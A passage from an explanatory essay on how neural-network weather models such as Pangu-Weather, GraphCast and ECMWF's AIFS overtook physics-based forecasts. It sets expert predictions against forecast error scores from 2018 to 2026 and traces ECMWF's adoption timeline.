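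**Benchmarks.** The article called for standard datasets with baseline scores, like those that had sped up progress in image recognition. It said such datasets were lacking, with WeatherBench a notable exception. WeatherBench had then been available for a year, but Keisler trained on ERA5 data at a higher resolution than it offered, and the later models used a higher resolution still. The essential resources were ERA5 itself and the scores that weather services already used.

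Schultz and colleagues also criticized how networks were tested. Machine learning researchers commonly assign examples to the training and test sets at random. If the weather at noon is in the training set and the weather at one o'clock is in the test set, the training data nearly contains the answer. Schultz and colleagues found this mistake in several environmental studies, where it made simple networks look better than they were. They recommended setting aside blocks of time much longer than the period over which weather conditions stay correlated. This was easy to do, and leading groups already did it by testing on separate years.

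**Methods suited to weather data.** The article's longest list concerns the ways in which weather data differ from photographs or speech. Schultz and colleagues found partial solutions to many of these problems but no method that handled all of them at once. The models of 2022 and 2023 solved some and avoided others:

| Property of weather data | Why it seemed difficult | What the later models did |
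|---|---|---|
| Gaps and errors in observations | Assimilation systems need a great deal of code to filter and correct them | Started from ERA5 or a live analysis, in which assimilation had already dealt with them |
| Interactions across many scales | Distant weather can matter as well as nearby weather | Used network designs that pass information over longer distances |
| Features that form and vanish within hours, such as thunderstorms | A network has to infer them from other variables | Mostly left them out and predicted the broader conditions |
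| Rare extremes | One place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade | Gave them little special treatment |

Extremes are still a weak point for AI forecasts. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that HRES, a physics-based model, forecast record-breaking events more accurately than AI models.

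The designs that helped with interactions across scales came mostly from outside meteorology. According to Olivetti and Messori, simple feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks still dominated weather research when Schultz and colleagues wrote. The later models used graph networks, an idea from 2009, and transformers, which researchers introduced for language in 2017 and adapted to images in 2020. A transformer calculates how relevant each part of its input is to the others, so it isn't limited to neighbouring points. All these methods existed before Schultz and colleagues' article came out, but someone still had to combine them with enough computing power, a fuller description of the atmosphere and ERA5. Olivetti and Messori give large technology companies much of the credit for that. It was a considerable achievement, but it was hardly a series of fundamental breakthroughs in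 the science of forecasting.

### Which part would be easiest to replace

Schultz and colleagues also predicted that deep learning would be better suited to replacing the entire chain than to replacing the forecast model alone, a prediction that can be checked without knowing what they would have counted as a breakthrough. The entire chain maps a large body of observations to a set of products, while the forecast model comes with a grid and other concepts from conventional simulation. They expected such a system to consist of several networks, each trained for particular products, because deep learning does best on narrow tasks.

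The opposite happened on both counts. The forecast model was the first part that neural networks could replace, and a single network predicted the whole set of atmospheric variables. The grid had looked like a burden, but it helped greatly because it let the networks learn from ERA5's complete maps. A network that starts from raw observations must also solve the assimilation problem.

Other remarks in the article have held up better. The researchers criticized colleagues who dismissed neural networks in general after getting poor results from very simple ones. They also warned that some supposed requirements for a good forecast, such as self-consistency, might only be habits from working with numerical models. Those models do not always conserve mass or energy exactly, and statistical post-processing makes their output even less consistent. Given this warning, it is odd that the researchers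 expected so much from physical constraints, although they added that it was not yet known how much prior knowledge a network would need.

Schultz and colleagues wrote that it was impossible to predict how much computing time deep learning would save, if any. ECMWF estimates that the new networks cut the energy needed for the forecasting step by a factor of roughly 1,000. Schultz and colleagues wanted any comparison to cover the whole forecasting chain, and the saving is smaller by that measure because the networks still depend on conventional data assimilation.

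### Hard, medium and soft AI

Schultz and colleagues' article appeared in a special issue that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in September 2019. Chantry, Christensen and colleagues introduced the issue with *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*, which divided the possible uses of machine learning into three kinds. "Hard AI" replaces the numerical model completely. "Medium AI" improves a forecast with tools trained on observations or other data, for example by correcting a model's systematic errors or replacing one of its components. "Soft AI" imitates an existing part of the model to save computing time, without making that part more accurate.

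The introduction called soft AI among the easiest gains available. For instance, a network could learn to reproduce the calculation of solar and heat radiation, and the computing time saved could be used to run the model on a finer grid. Dueben's lecture described an attempt at ECMWF where the network ran about ten times faster than the original code but made the forecasts worse. According to ECMWF, most researchers concentrated on soft and medium AI in those years.

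Chantry and colleagues considered nowcasting a good place to start with hard AI and saw potential for forecasts a day or two ahead. In the medium range, existing networks lost skill after a few days, so they found it "currently difficult to envisage" hard AI outperforming numerical models. They thought machine learning was more likely to outperform numerical models in seasonal forecasting, where those models make large systematic errors over several months.

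This ranking made sense if the strength of the competing numerical models mattered most, since those models are strongest in the medium range. But a network can also learn most from the record at that range, because forty years contain about 58,000 six-hour steps and only 40 winters. Chantry and colleagues acknowledged that the shortage of data affected seasonal forecasts too. In 2025 ECMWF reported that its network beat the IFS on the vast majority of medium-range scores, but for seasonal forecasts it reported only that models from other groups had shown skill.

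The discussion at the workshop was less pessimistic than the introduction. Participants discussed hard AI at length and reached no consensus on whether it would outperform conventional tools in the medium range. Those who worked on high-performance computing were optimistic because they expected chips designed for deep learning to greatly increase computing power. Dueben's *Machine Learning at the ECMWF*, from a later workshop in October 2020, describes the opposite attitude, that of a "conservative domain scientist" who regards machine learning as "a wave passing by" and many of its methods as not really new.

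The written record therefore contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Dueben and Palmer wrote the introduction with two others, and Palmer had also written the sceptical essay of 2020. The optimists from the computing side put less in writing. It is fair to conclude that several prominent specialists were doubtful, but not that the whole field agreed with them.

### Durran's case for a revolution

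The clearest written optimism came from the University of Washington group. In *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*, a conference talk of 13 October 2021, Durran, Weyn and colleagues concluded that deep learning had "the potential to revolutionize weather forecasting" and compared its possible impact to that of numerical prediction in the 1950s.

They argued in part that numerical models are less purely physical than people assume. Mathematicians can analyse how accurately a program solves the equations of motion, but the parameterisations for clouds, rain and radiation are empirical, and modellers judge them by how well they work. If much of a conventional model already rests on formulas fitted to data, a model that learns everything from data is not a very different kind of model.

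Their network was also fast enough to make very large ensembles practical, producing a one-week forecast in a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. The group trained 32 versions of the network and ran each from ten starting states, for 320 forecasts. ECMWF's extended-range ensemble was much smaller, but it used nine variables on 91 vertical levels and an 18 km grid for the first 15 days, while the Washington network used six two-dimensional fields on a grid of about 150 km.

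Over the first two weeks, the network's ensemble was about three days of lead time behind ECMWF's on Z500. For weekly averages five to six weeks ahead, the two were nearly level. No system has much skill at that range, so matching ECMWF there is a modest achievement, but the result does show that the network could run for six weeks without becoming unstable. Weyn had already presented these results at a workshop in 2020, the same year Dueben gave instability as a reason for doubt.

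The medium-range scores gave little sign of the coming change, since a gap of three days was no smaller than the group's own estimate for its 2020 network. Durran and colleagues were right about the size of the change and the importance of speed mainly because of their argument about how forecasting works. Keisler released his model four months after the talk.

### No dates and no odds

None of these specialists gave a probability that a neural network would outscore the best physical model by a certain year. There also seem to be no surveys or public forecasting questions on this from before 2022. Metaculus has some related questions. *Will an AI model be developed before 2030 that can accurately predict* is about local weather up to six months ahead, and 117 forecasters put the chance at about 1%. *Will 10-day out weather forecasting reach 60% accuracy before 2029?*, by exoplanet_emma,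 is about an improvement that could come from either a better physical model or a neural network.

Dueben's lecture comes closest to a dated forecast. One slide covers what machine learning for weather prediction will look like in ten years, around 2030. It shows a scale from "no long-term effect" to replacing conventional models, with a note that the range of uncertainty is still very large. That range is wide enough to include any outcome, including what has happened so far. ECMWF's *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* later described the centre's 2021 ten-year roadmap as an attempt at "the impossible".

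A common way to grade a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$. Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and a probability of 50% always scores 0.25. To grade Dueben's "Unlikely…", one has to supply the event, the deadline and the number:

| Possible meaning of "Unlikely" | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
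|---|---|---|---|
| A network outscores HRES on most measures by the end of 2021 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| A network outscores HRES on most measures by the end of 2023 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The same event and deadline, with a milder "unlikely" | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| ECMWF stops running its physical model by the end of 2025 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The same word is either an excellent prediction or a very poor one, depending on how it is read. His slide asked whether ECMWF could "trash the conventional models", which fits the last row best. But the reasons he gave suggested that networks would produce poor weather forecasts, which fits the other rows.

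Later recollections are too vague to grade as predictions. *The quiet AI revolution in weather forecasting*, from the University of Cambridge, reported that only a year earlier researchers had thought competitive machine learning unlikely "any time soon". This supports the impression of general surprise, but it names nobody, and "soon" could mean two years or twenty. Optimistic predictions are no easier to grade. Durran and colleagues said that deep learning had the potential to revolutionize forecasting, which would have remained defensible even if nothing had happened for another decade.

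## How forecast scores improved from 2018 to 2026

The specialists of 2020 and 2021 gave no dates, but the scores have them. Nearly every group reported the RMSE of Z500, which puts most of the networks from 2018 to 2026 on one scale, even though the tests differed. The errors for single forecasts, in m²/s² (about ten units to a metre of height), were as follows:

| Date | Network | 3 days | 5 days | Physics-based forecast in the same test (3 / 5 days) | Test conditions |
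|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dueben and Bauer's toy model | No comparable score | No comparable score | – | 6° grid; beat persistence, which scored 936 and 1,033 in WeatherBench |
| March 2020 | Washington network | 373 | 611 | 154 / 334 | 2017–2018, scored on a 5.6° grid |
| August 2020 | Resnet | 268 | 499 | 154 / 334 | The same; separate versions for three and five days |
| February 2022 | Keisler's network | Somewhat above ECMWF's | Somewhat above ECMWF's | – | Started from ERA5, with six hours deducted from each lead time |
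| February 2022 | FourCastNet | Above 190 | 485 | 153 / 334 | 2018, started from ERA5 |
| November 2022 | Pangu-Weather | 135 | 297 | 153 / 334 | 2018, started from ERA5 and scored against it |
| December 2022 | GraphCast | – | 278 | – / 309 | Later comparison, test year not stated |
| 2025 | AIFS | 5 to 15% below the IFS | 5 to 15% below the IFS | – | Range for most variables out to 15 days, not for Z500 alone |
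| January 2026 | PARADIS | – | 273 | – / 309 | Same comparison as GraphCast |

The scores for GraphCast and PARADIS, a network with a 1° grid, come from Wizwand's *Weather Forecasting on ERA5 5-day lead time*, a web page that collects benchmark results. The range for AIFS comes from ECMWF, which built the network.

Comparing a network with the physics-based forecast in the same row is safer than comparing networks down a column. For example, Pangu-Weather's five-day error in its developers' test was 297, 11% below the IFS's 334. Wizwand lists almost the same error for Pangu-Weather, 299, but this is only 3% below HRES's 309. A different test year, a newer IFS or a different reference analysis could each have lowered the physics-based score.

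### FourCastNet

In February 2022, the same month that Keisler released his model, the chipmaker NVIDIA and its academic partners released *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a network that worked on ERA5's full 0.25° grid, which has about a million points, compared with 2,048 in the grid used by the 2020 Resnet. They wanted the finer grid because surface winds and rain depend on mountains, coasts and other details that a coarse grid leaves out.

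A transformer needs a lot of computation on such a grid. If it cuts the map into squares of eight by eight points, there are 16,200 squares, and comparing each with all the others takes about 262 million comparisons per layer. FourCastNet uses a Fourier transform instead, which describes the map as a sum of waves of different lengths. A small neural network adjusts the waves, and a reverse transform turns them back into a map. Distant places can still affect each other because long waves span the globe. With N squares, the work grows with N log N rather than N², and N log N is roughly 230,000 for this map. Pathak and colleagues estimated that the Resnet would have needed 83 GB of memory on this grid, while FourCastNet needed about 10 GB.

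The FourCastNet paper reported that the model was comparable to the IFS up to about three days ahead and then fell behind. In the first two days, it was ahead on some important variables, including rain, wind and temperature. The paper did not count how many targets the model won and lost. FourCastNet produced a week's forecast in less than two seconds.

However, the finer grid improved Z500 forecasts surprisingly little. FourCastNet had about 500 times as many grid points as the Resnet, yet its five-day error was only 3% lower, a difference well within the uncertainty of comparing two different tests. Keisler did much better on a coarser 1° grid. He gave his network 13 vertical levels, while FourCastNet had data from only a few, and trained it on chains of up to twelve steps, compared with two for FourCastNet. The comparison doesn't prove that these choices made the difference, but it suggests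 that something other than resolution had limited the earlier networks' accuracy.

### Pangu-Weather

Nine months later, six researchers at Huawei announced that their network had beaten the IFS. Their paper, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), quoted Schultz and colleagues' statement about "fundamental breakthroughs" and replied that "the breakthrough comes much earlier than they thought."

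Earlier networks mostly treated the atmosphere as a stack of flat maps. Pangu-Weather is a transformer that works on a three-dimensional block of air. Its data cover five variables at each of 13 levels and four more at the surface, 69 in total. It compares each piece of the block with nearby pieces above, below and to the sides. It also learns separate adjustments for different latitudes and heights, because the same pattern can mean different things near the equator and near the pole.

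The second change reduced the number of steps. Bi and colleagues trained four networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and combined them in the fewest possible steps. A seven-day forecast takes seven 24-hour steps, compared with 28 for a six-hour network. However, a 71-hour forecast takes eight steps (two of 24 hours, three of 6, one of 3 and two of 1), compared with three for a 72-hour forecast, and for some variables the 71-hour forecast is clearly less accurate.

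Keisler had found that longer steps made his forecasts worse, which seems to conflict with Huawei's result. The difference in training probably explains this. Keisler trained his network on chains of steps, so it learned to cope with its own errors. Huawei trained each network on a single step, which did nothing to limit errors over a long chain, so taking fewer steps helped more. Training on single steps also saved memory, which allowed a larger network.

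Bi and colleagues reported lower errors than the IFS for every variable they compared, at every lead time from one hour to a week. For Z500 and the temperature at about 1.5 km, the gain equaled 10 to 15 hours of lead time, or four to six years of progress at the old rate of one day per decade. The journal version, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, has the same Z500 score.

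The claim about "every variable" did not cover sea-level pressure, because server problems at ECMWF prevented that comparison. More importantly, the IFS forecast in the main comparison seems to have been the ensemble's unperturbed member, with a grid of about 18 km, rather than HRES, with its 9 km grid. Bi and colleagues took their IFS upper-air forecasts from TIGGE, a public archive of ensemble forecasts, and described HRES as a "stronger competitor" that they used only for tropical cyclones. The difference probably matters little for Z500, but it means that Huawei's main comparison did not show wins over HRES.

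Bi and colleagues also noticed that their network's accuracy was still rising when their computing budget ran out, after 100 passes through the training data. The network had almost the same record to learn from as the Resnet but had not reached the kind of ceiling that Rasp and Thuerey had inferred.

### GraphCast

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released on 24 December 2022, is an enlarged version of Keisler's design. It predicts 227 variables at each of about a million points. That is about 236 million numbers per step, compared with about 5 million for Keisler's network. The main change to the network itself, as Rasp and colleagues describe it, is that GraphCast overlays meshes of different coarseness, so a message can cover a long distance in one round instead of passing from neighbour to neighbour as in Keisler's network. Like Keisler, DeepMind trained the network on chains of up to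 twelve six-hour steps.

Three different figures for GraphCast's wins over HRES are in circulation:

| Version | Share of targets | Number of targets | Targets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, December 2022 | 90.0% | 2,760 | About 2,484 |
| DeepMind's website, November 2023 | 89.3%, "significantly" better | 2,760 | About 2,465 |
| Journal article, 2023 | 90% | 1,380 | About 1,242 |

A target is one variable at one lead time. The preprint, *GraphCast* (2022), has 2,760 targets, from 69 variables at 40 lead times, one every six hours for ten days. The article by Lam and colleagues (2023) in *Science* has exactly half as many, which is consistent with the same 69 variables at twelve-hour intervals. The abstract on DeepMind's website, *GraphCast* (2023), covers the larger set but uses the wording "significantly more accurate", so the 19 or so targets missing from its count are probably narrow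 wins that failed a statistical test. The three figures describe essentially the same result.

Winning on 90% of 2,760 targets is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the targets are correlated. A model that predicts Z500 well at 72 hours will usually predict it well at 78 hours too, and its wind and temperature forecasts will also benefit. The share of wins also doesn't measure their size. In Wizwand's comparison, GraphCast's five-day error was 10% lower than that of HRES for Z500 and 17% lower for temperature at about 1.5 km.

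WeatherBench 2 gave the networks a common test in 2023. Its developers, from Google and ECMWF, scored two forecasts a day for all of 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and several newer networks compared well with HRES. The ensemble mean, the average of ECMWF's 50 perturbed forecasts, was harder to beat, and the best single-forecast networks had lower errors than it for only the first three to six days, depending on the variable.

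In the test, the networks' errors also rose and fell every six hours relative to HRES. Rasp and colleagues traced this pattern to the way ERA5, the reference data, uses observations, rather than to the weather. For a forecast that starts at midnight, the 6 a.m. state comes from the same batch of observations as the starting state, so the network only has to reproduce the version of the IFS behind ERA5. By noon a new batch has corrected the analysis, and the network has to predict that correction too.

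### ECMWF tests Pangu-Weather

Huawei and DeepMind had both tested their own models on past weather. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather at ECMWF, which develops its main competitor, the IFS. They started Pangu-Weather from the same operational analysis as the 9 km IFS forecast. The main test periods were the summer of 2022 and the following winter, neither of which was in its training data. They scored upper-air forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere against ECMWF's operational analysis, and temperature near the ground against readings from European weather stations.

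In winter, for lead times beyond three days, Pangu-Weather's errors were about as large as the IFS's. Two days ahead, it was better on temperature at about 1.5 km but worse on Z500, especially in summer, mainly because an error developed quickly over the central Arctic. Comparison with weather stations gave similar results. Huawei's lead of 11 or 12% had therefore disappeared. The result was still remarkable for a network that ran in seconds on a 28 km grid, and it came from an institution with no stake in the network's success.

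ECMWF also included forecasts from the 2016 version of the IFS, which helped produce Pangu-Weather's training data. These forecasts started from ERA5 and used a grid of similar size. Pangu-Weather was more accurate beyond three days. A network trained on a physical model's reanalysis can therefore forecast better than that model, presumably because observations keep correcting the reanalysis and the network learns from the corrected states.

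**Smoothing.** A forecast can lower its RMSE by predicting weaker anomalies when it is unsure. The possible gain is easy to estimate. Suppose the forecast and actual anomalies have the same typical size, σ, and a correlation of r. Multiplying every forecast anomaly by r gives the lowest error:

$$\text{before: } \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} \qquad \text{after: } \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

At about seven days, when the IFS has an r of around 0.8, the error falls 5%, from 0.632σ to 0.600σ. At r = 0.95 the gain is only about 1%. Selective smoothing can do better by removing only the features that are hardest to predict, as an ensemble mean does. But according to Rasp, the ensemble mean has roughly the same Z500 error as HRES at three days, so smoothing cannot explain Pangu-Weather's 12% lead at that range in Huawei's test.

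Ben Bouallègue and colleagues checked directly for smoothing by measuring the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies, which they call activity. Smoothing a forecast reduces its activity. Pangu-Weather's activity was similar to the IFS's for both upper-air variables and did not fall significantly with lead time. Its maps lacked small-scale detail, but such detail contributes little to these scores.

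The effect of the starting data is harder to isolate. If ERA5's longer look-ahead helps Pangu-Weather as much as it helped GraphCast (up to 5%), it could account for nearly half of Pangu-Weather's lead in Huawei's test. Yet ECMWF found that Pangu-Weather generally did better with the operational analysis than with ERA5 for roughly the first four days. The operational analysis comes from a newer IFS with a finer grid, which Ben Bouallègue and colleagues consider an advantage. ECMWF also scored forecasts against this analysis, so a forecast that started from it had no initial error. Huawei's test gave Pangu-Weather the same benefit with ERA5. The rest of the lost lead probably reflects ECMWF's upgrades to the IFS since 2018.

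The test also found that Pangu-Weather's average error drifted steadily in one direction as the forecast went on, particularly for Z500, while that of the IFS levelled off. RMSE partly hides this drift, which post-processing can correct. The two systems behaved alike in other ways. Their daily errors over Europe six days ahead had a correlation of 0.54, and both failed badly for 6 February 2023. Some weather is evidently hard to predict from a given analysis, whichever model makes the forecast.

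### An extrapolation from August 2020

A forecaster in August 2020 could have tried to date the overtaking from the scores. The Washington network had appeared in March with a three-day error of 373, and the Resnet had reduced it to 268 five months later. The IFS stood at 154. If each five-month step cut the error by the same ratio, the number of further steps needed was

$$n=\frac{\ln(268/154)}{\ln(373/268)}=\frac{0.554}{0.331}\approx 1.7$$

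That is a little over eight months, which gives a predicted date of April 2021. The first published score below the IFS was Pangu-Weather's in November 2022, 19 months later than predicted. The wait was 27 months, more than three times as long as the extrapolation implied. The extrapolation was still a better guide than Rasp and Thuerey's conclusion that the gap was unlikely to close.

But this would have been mostly luck. Other choices were just as defensible in August 2020:

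| Assumption | Implied date |
|---|---|
| The error falls by the same ratio in each step | April 2021 |
| The error falls by the same amount, 105, in each step | January 2021 |
| Start from WeatherBench's simple network of February 2020 (626) | December 2020 |
| Use five-day scores from the best three-day method (611, then 523) | October 2021 |
| Leave out the Resnet's training on climate simulations (314 instead of 268) | May 2022 |
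| The error approaches a floor of 200 | Never |

The last row is the most damaging. A curve that falls towards a floor $F$ has the form

$$E(n)=F+(E_0-F)\,q^n$$

With $E_0$ = 373 and $F$ = 200, setting $q$ to 0.39 makes the curve pass through 373 and 268, and it never reaches 154. A curve that overtakes the IFS within a year fits the same two scores, so the scores gave no basis for choosing between the curves. Rasp and Thuerey's tests of network size were some evidence for a floor, but choosing required judging whether that evidence would apply to a different kind of network.

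The two networks also differed in method and training data, and nothing suggested that a third group would find an equally large improvement five months later.

### Trend, break or investment

The networks improved much faster than physics-based forecasting had. In WeatherBench, the IFS's error grew by about 47% for each extra day between days three and five, so gaining a day of lead time means cutting the error by about a third. Physics-based forecasting's gain of one day per decade is therefore equivalent to cutting the error by just under 4% a year. Between August 2020 and November 2022, the best published three-day error for a network fell from 268 to 135, or by about 26% a year.

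It was not a break from the networks' own record, because their improvement from 373 to 268 in five months had been more than twice as fast. But there was also no steady trend to plot. Very few comparable scores existed, and for 18 months after the Resnet there was little sign of progress on Z500. In October 2021, Durran and colleagues' ensemble was still about three days behind ECMWF's. Then two networks appeared in the same month, one of them nearly level with the IFS, and networks took the lead before the end of the year.

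Technology companies entered the field that same year. Magnusson's ECMWF slides, *Machine Learning in NWP*, list NVIDIA first, in February 2022, followed by Huawei in November, DeepMind in December and Microsoft in January 2023. Alibaba had a model by the middle of 2023. These companies used far more hardware than university groups had. Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) trained a version of *FourCastNet* on 3,072 graphics processors in 67 minutes.

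If investment had caused the jump, though, scores should follow computing fairly closely, and they don't:

| Network | Developer | Training | Processor-hours | Z500 against ECMWF's physics-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's | One person | 1 processor, 5.5 days | 130 | Somewhat worse |
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA and partners | 64 processors, 16 hours | 1,000 | 45% worse at five days |
| FuXi | Fudan University | 8 processors, 8 days | 1,500 | Better |
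| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 32 processors, 4 weeks | 21,500 | 10% better at five days |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 192 processors, 16 days for each of four networks | 295,000 | 3 to 11% better at five days |

The processors differ in speed, so the hours are only a rough guide. Even so, Keisler closed most of the gap with about an eighth of FourCastNet's processor-hours. FuXi, released in 2023, joined the leading models with less than a tenth of GraphCast's processor-hours. The choice of network also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Lessig (2024), in *Machine learning for weather prediction*, a lecture at ECMWF, noted that a range of designs achieved similar scores.

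The main obstacle was most likely finding a setup that worked, with a full description of the atmosphere and training that kept errors from building up. Keisler found one using a single processor. Company money then paid for quarter-degree grids and much larger networks, which turned near parity into a lead within ten months. Without the companies, machine-learned forecasts would probably have taken the lead later, but FuXi's small budget suggests the delay would have been short.

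### Slower gains since 2023

Single-forecast Z500 scores have improved slowly since then. In Wizwand's comparison, GraphCast has a five-day error of 278. PARADIS, which came out three years later and leads the list, has an error of 273. That is an improvement of 2%, or about 0.6% a year, well below the old rate for physical models. PARADIS uses a 1° grid, so some of the progress has been in getting the same accuracy from less detail.

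The lead over the IFS has not grown much either. AIFS led by 5 to 15% in 2025, a range that includes GraphCast's earlier lead of 10%. Keeping a similar lead is a somewhat greater achievement than it looks, because the IFS had improved in the meantime.

The Z500 score has also become a poor measure of the leading groups' goals. Beyond the first few days, a single forecast can lower its error only by moving towards the ensemble mean, which makes it less realistic. The groups have put most of their effort into ensembles, finer grids and rain. Google reports that WeatherNext 2, its 2025 ensemble model, improved on its predecessor GenCast by around 10 to 20% across variables and lead times. GenCast dates from December 2023, so this is a much faster rate of improvement than for single forecasts.

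WeatherNext 3, from 2026, predicts some surface variables on a 5 km grid, compared with 25 km for WeatherNext 2. Google reports that its rain forecasts score up to 50% better than physics-based ones, and says it is the most accurate global model so far in live tests by the company Brightband. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) still describes the model as experimental. Its first author, Stephan Rasp, built the 2020 Resnet with Thuerey.

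## How ECMWF went from low expectations to daily use

ECMWF ran the system that the networks had to beat, and also had to decide whether to use such networks itself. On 26 January 2021, it launched a ten-year strategy and a ten-year roadmap for machine learning (ECMWF, 2021). One goal of the strategy was to run ensemble forecasts on a grid of three to four kilometres, which takes enormous computing power. ECMWF planned to use machine learning throughout the forecasting process to help with such problems.

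### The 2021 roadmap

ECMWF's roadmap, whose lead author was Dueben, has thirteen milestones for 2021 to 2025. Most concern people and equipment: a yearly conference, a network of experts across the member states, a training course, a machine learning team spread across the centre, enough graphics processors, and standard software on the main computers. Others include publishing four benchmark datasets by mid-2022 and having five machine learning applications in the operational workflow by the end of 2023. The milestone for 2025 is to use machine learning to speed up conventional model components in at least two cases.

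Dueben and his co-authors deliberately left out scientific milestones, so none of the milestones is about forecast accuracy. They explained that "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs" and that there were too many projects for a short document. They did name the uses most likely to become operational within three years, including processing observations, correcting biases in data assimilation, imitating parameterisations and post-processing. All of these were soft or medium AI in the Oxford workshop's terms.

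One row of an appendix listing 25 projects covers forecasting entirely by neural network. Under "status", it lists Dueben and Bauer's toy model and the WeatherBench dataset. The next step was to explore irregular grids with EPFL, a Swiss university.

The roadmap also describes 2031, when machine learning would be "fully integrated" into forecasting and its specialists would be hard to tell from other scientists. Researchers would know how to build conservation laws into a network, and using a network would be as routine as converting data from one grid to another. The description leaves open whether a network would produce the forecast itself.

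Dueben and his co-authors did, however, want to find out where machine learning "fits into, benefits or replaces" existing methods. They also mentioned work on networks with many millions of parameters taking in the three-dimensional state of the global atmosphere, which is a fair description of the models of 2022 and 2023. But they presented these networks as a way to explore the limits of the method and prepare for later applications, and set no date for using one.

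### "Not a wise investment"

In June 2023, five ECMWF staff members wrote more bluntly that the centre had regarded full neural-network forecasting as an interesting research problem that was unlikely to become operational, and therefore "not a wise investment of ECMWF resources". They wrote this after the outcome was clear, so hindsight may have made the earlier doubts seem stronger. But they were admitting a misjudgement, and their account agrees with the appendix of the roadmap and with Dueben's "Unlikely…" of 2020.

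Matthew Chantry, ECMWF's machine learning coordinator, said much the same to the Financial Times in November 2023. Progress had come "far sooner and more impressively than we expected even two years ago", according to the version of the article in OODA Loop's *AI outperforms conventional weather forecasting methods for first time*. Keisler released his network in February 2022, three months after the date Chantry was comparing against.

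A low chance of success doesn't by itself make an investment unwise, since the cost and the possible gain matter too. Chantry (2023), in *AI models at ECMWF*, put the staff of the centre's later machine learning project at the equivalent of about 15 full-time people, or 3% of a staff of roughly 500. Two years of their work equals 0.06 years of work by the whole centre. ECMWF (2026) compared the gain in skill from its own network to about ten years of research and development. On these figures, an early project would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above

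$$p=\frac{0.03\times 2}{10}=0.6\%$$

Haiden and colleagues' scores imply a smaller gain of a little over three years, which puts the threshold at about 2%. The calculation overstates the case for an early start, because it leaves out the cost of computing and uses a gain whose size nobody knew in 2021. Still, most people who call something unlikely mean a chance well above 2%. A first test could also have been very cheap, as Keisler's $370 training run showed.

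### From outside models to AIFS

In early 2023, a few months after Huawei announced Pangu-Weather, ECMWF became the first forecasting centre to run the new networks in real time, according to ECMWF's 2025 history of the subject. It started them from its own operational analysis and put their maps on its public charts page. Staff also wrote and published a program, ai-models, that runs several of the networks through a single interface.

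Work on a prototype of ECMWF's own network began at about the same time, and a four-year machine learning project followed that summer. The project aimed to continue the roadmap's plan to combine machine learning with the physical model, build a network that starts from a conventional analysis, and forecast directly from observations. It relied on people who already worked at the centre, and Chantry warned of "hard decisions on slowing development in some areas". ECMWF also set a target of an operational machine-learned ensemble within two years, the kind of target it had avoided in 2021.

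On 13 October 2023, ECMWF (2023) released a first version of the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), with a grid of about 1° and 13 pressure levels. ECMWF called the system "barely a few months old". The team chose a graph neural network, as Keisler and DeepMind had, partly because it works on the nearly evenly spaced grids that the IFS uses. The Director-General, Florence Rabier, wrote in *The AIFS is launched* that the centre had decided to launch it "in the wake of several companies' initiatives". This first version already had a lower Z500 error than the IFS, and the difference grew with lead time.

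A January 2024 update to AIFS reduced the grid spacing from 111 km to 28 km and added a transformer. The first experimental ensemble followed in June. The single-forecast version, AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025, and the ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025. ECMWF met its two-year target almost to the week.

Version 2 of both systems went live on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade of the IFS. The new version included ECMWF's first machine-learned forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2's wave height errors are around 10% smaller than those of the upgraded IFS.

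ECMWF has since released two experimental versions for other tasks. One, introduced in October 2026, forecasts aerosols and reactive gases for ten days (ECMWF, 2026). The other, released on 4 December, forecasts up to six weeks ahead and takes steps of 24 hours instead of six so that fewer errors build up. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), it matches the IFS ensemble from the second week to the sixth. It also gives useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical storms, for about eight days longer.

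### How long it took

The adoption lag depends on which event counts as the first evidence, and on whether AIFS Single or AIFS ENS counts as adoption:

| Starting point | Date | Months to AIFS Single | Months to AIFS ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's network comes close to ECMWF's scores | February 2022 | 36 | 41 |
| Pangu-Weather beats the IFS in Huawei's test | November 2022 | 27 | 32 |
| ECMWF reports that the scores hold up in its own tests | June 2023 | 20 | 25 |
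| ECMWF releases the first AIFS | October 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind's GenCast beats ECMWF's ensemble in its developers' test | December 2023 | – | 19 |

ECMWF began daily use of a machine-learned model for single forecasts 27 months after Pangu-Weather provided the first public evidence that a network could match the IFS. For ensembles, the first such evidence was GenCast, and the lag was 19 months. Both lags are short for this field, where 4D-Var took more than ten years.

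Some delay was unavoidable, because even a routine IFS upgrade takes months to introduce. ECMWF declared the 2026 upgrade ready in September 2025 and put it into operation eight months later, after its staff and users had tested it further. By contrast, ECMWF had maps from the outside networks on its public charts page within a few months of Huawei's paper. Most of the delay therefore came between displaying the forecasts and guaranteeing them as a service.

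ECMWF could have shortened the lag by making an outside network operational. But Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain, and Chantry argued in 2023 that the centre had to learn to develop such systems itself because they would need regular upgrades, as conventional models do.

### What filled the time

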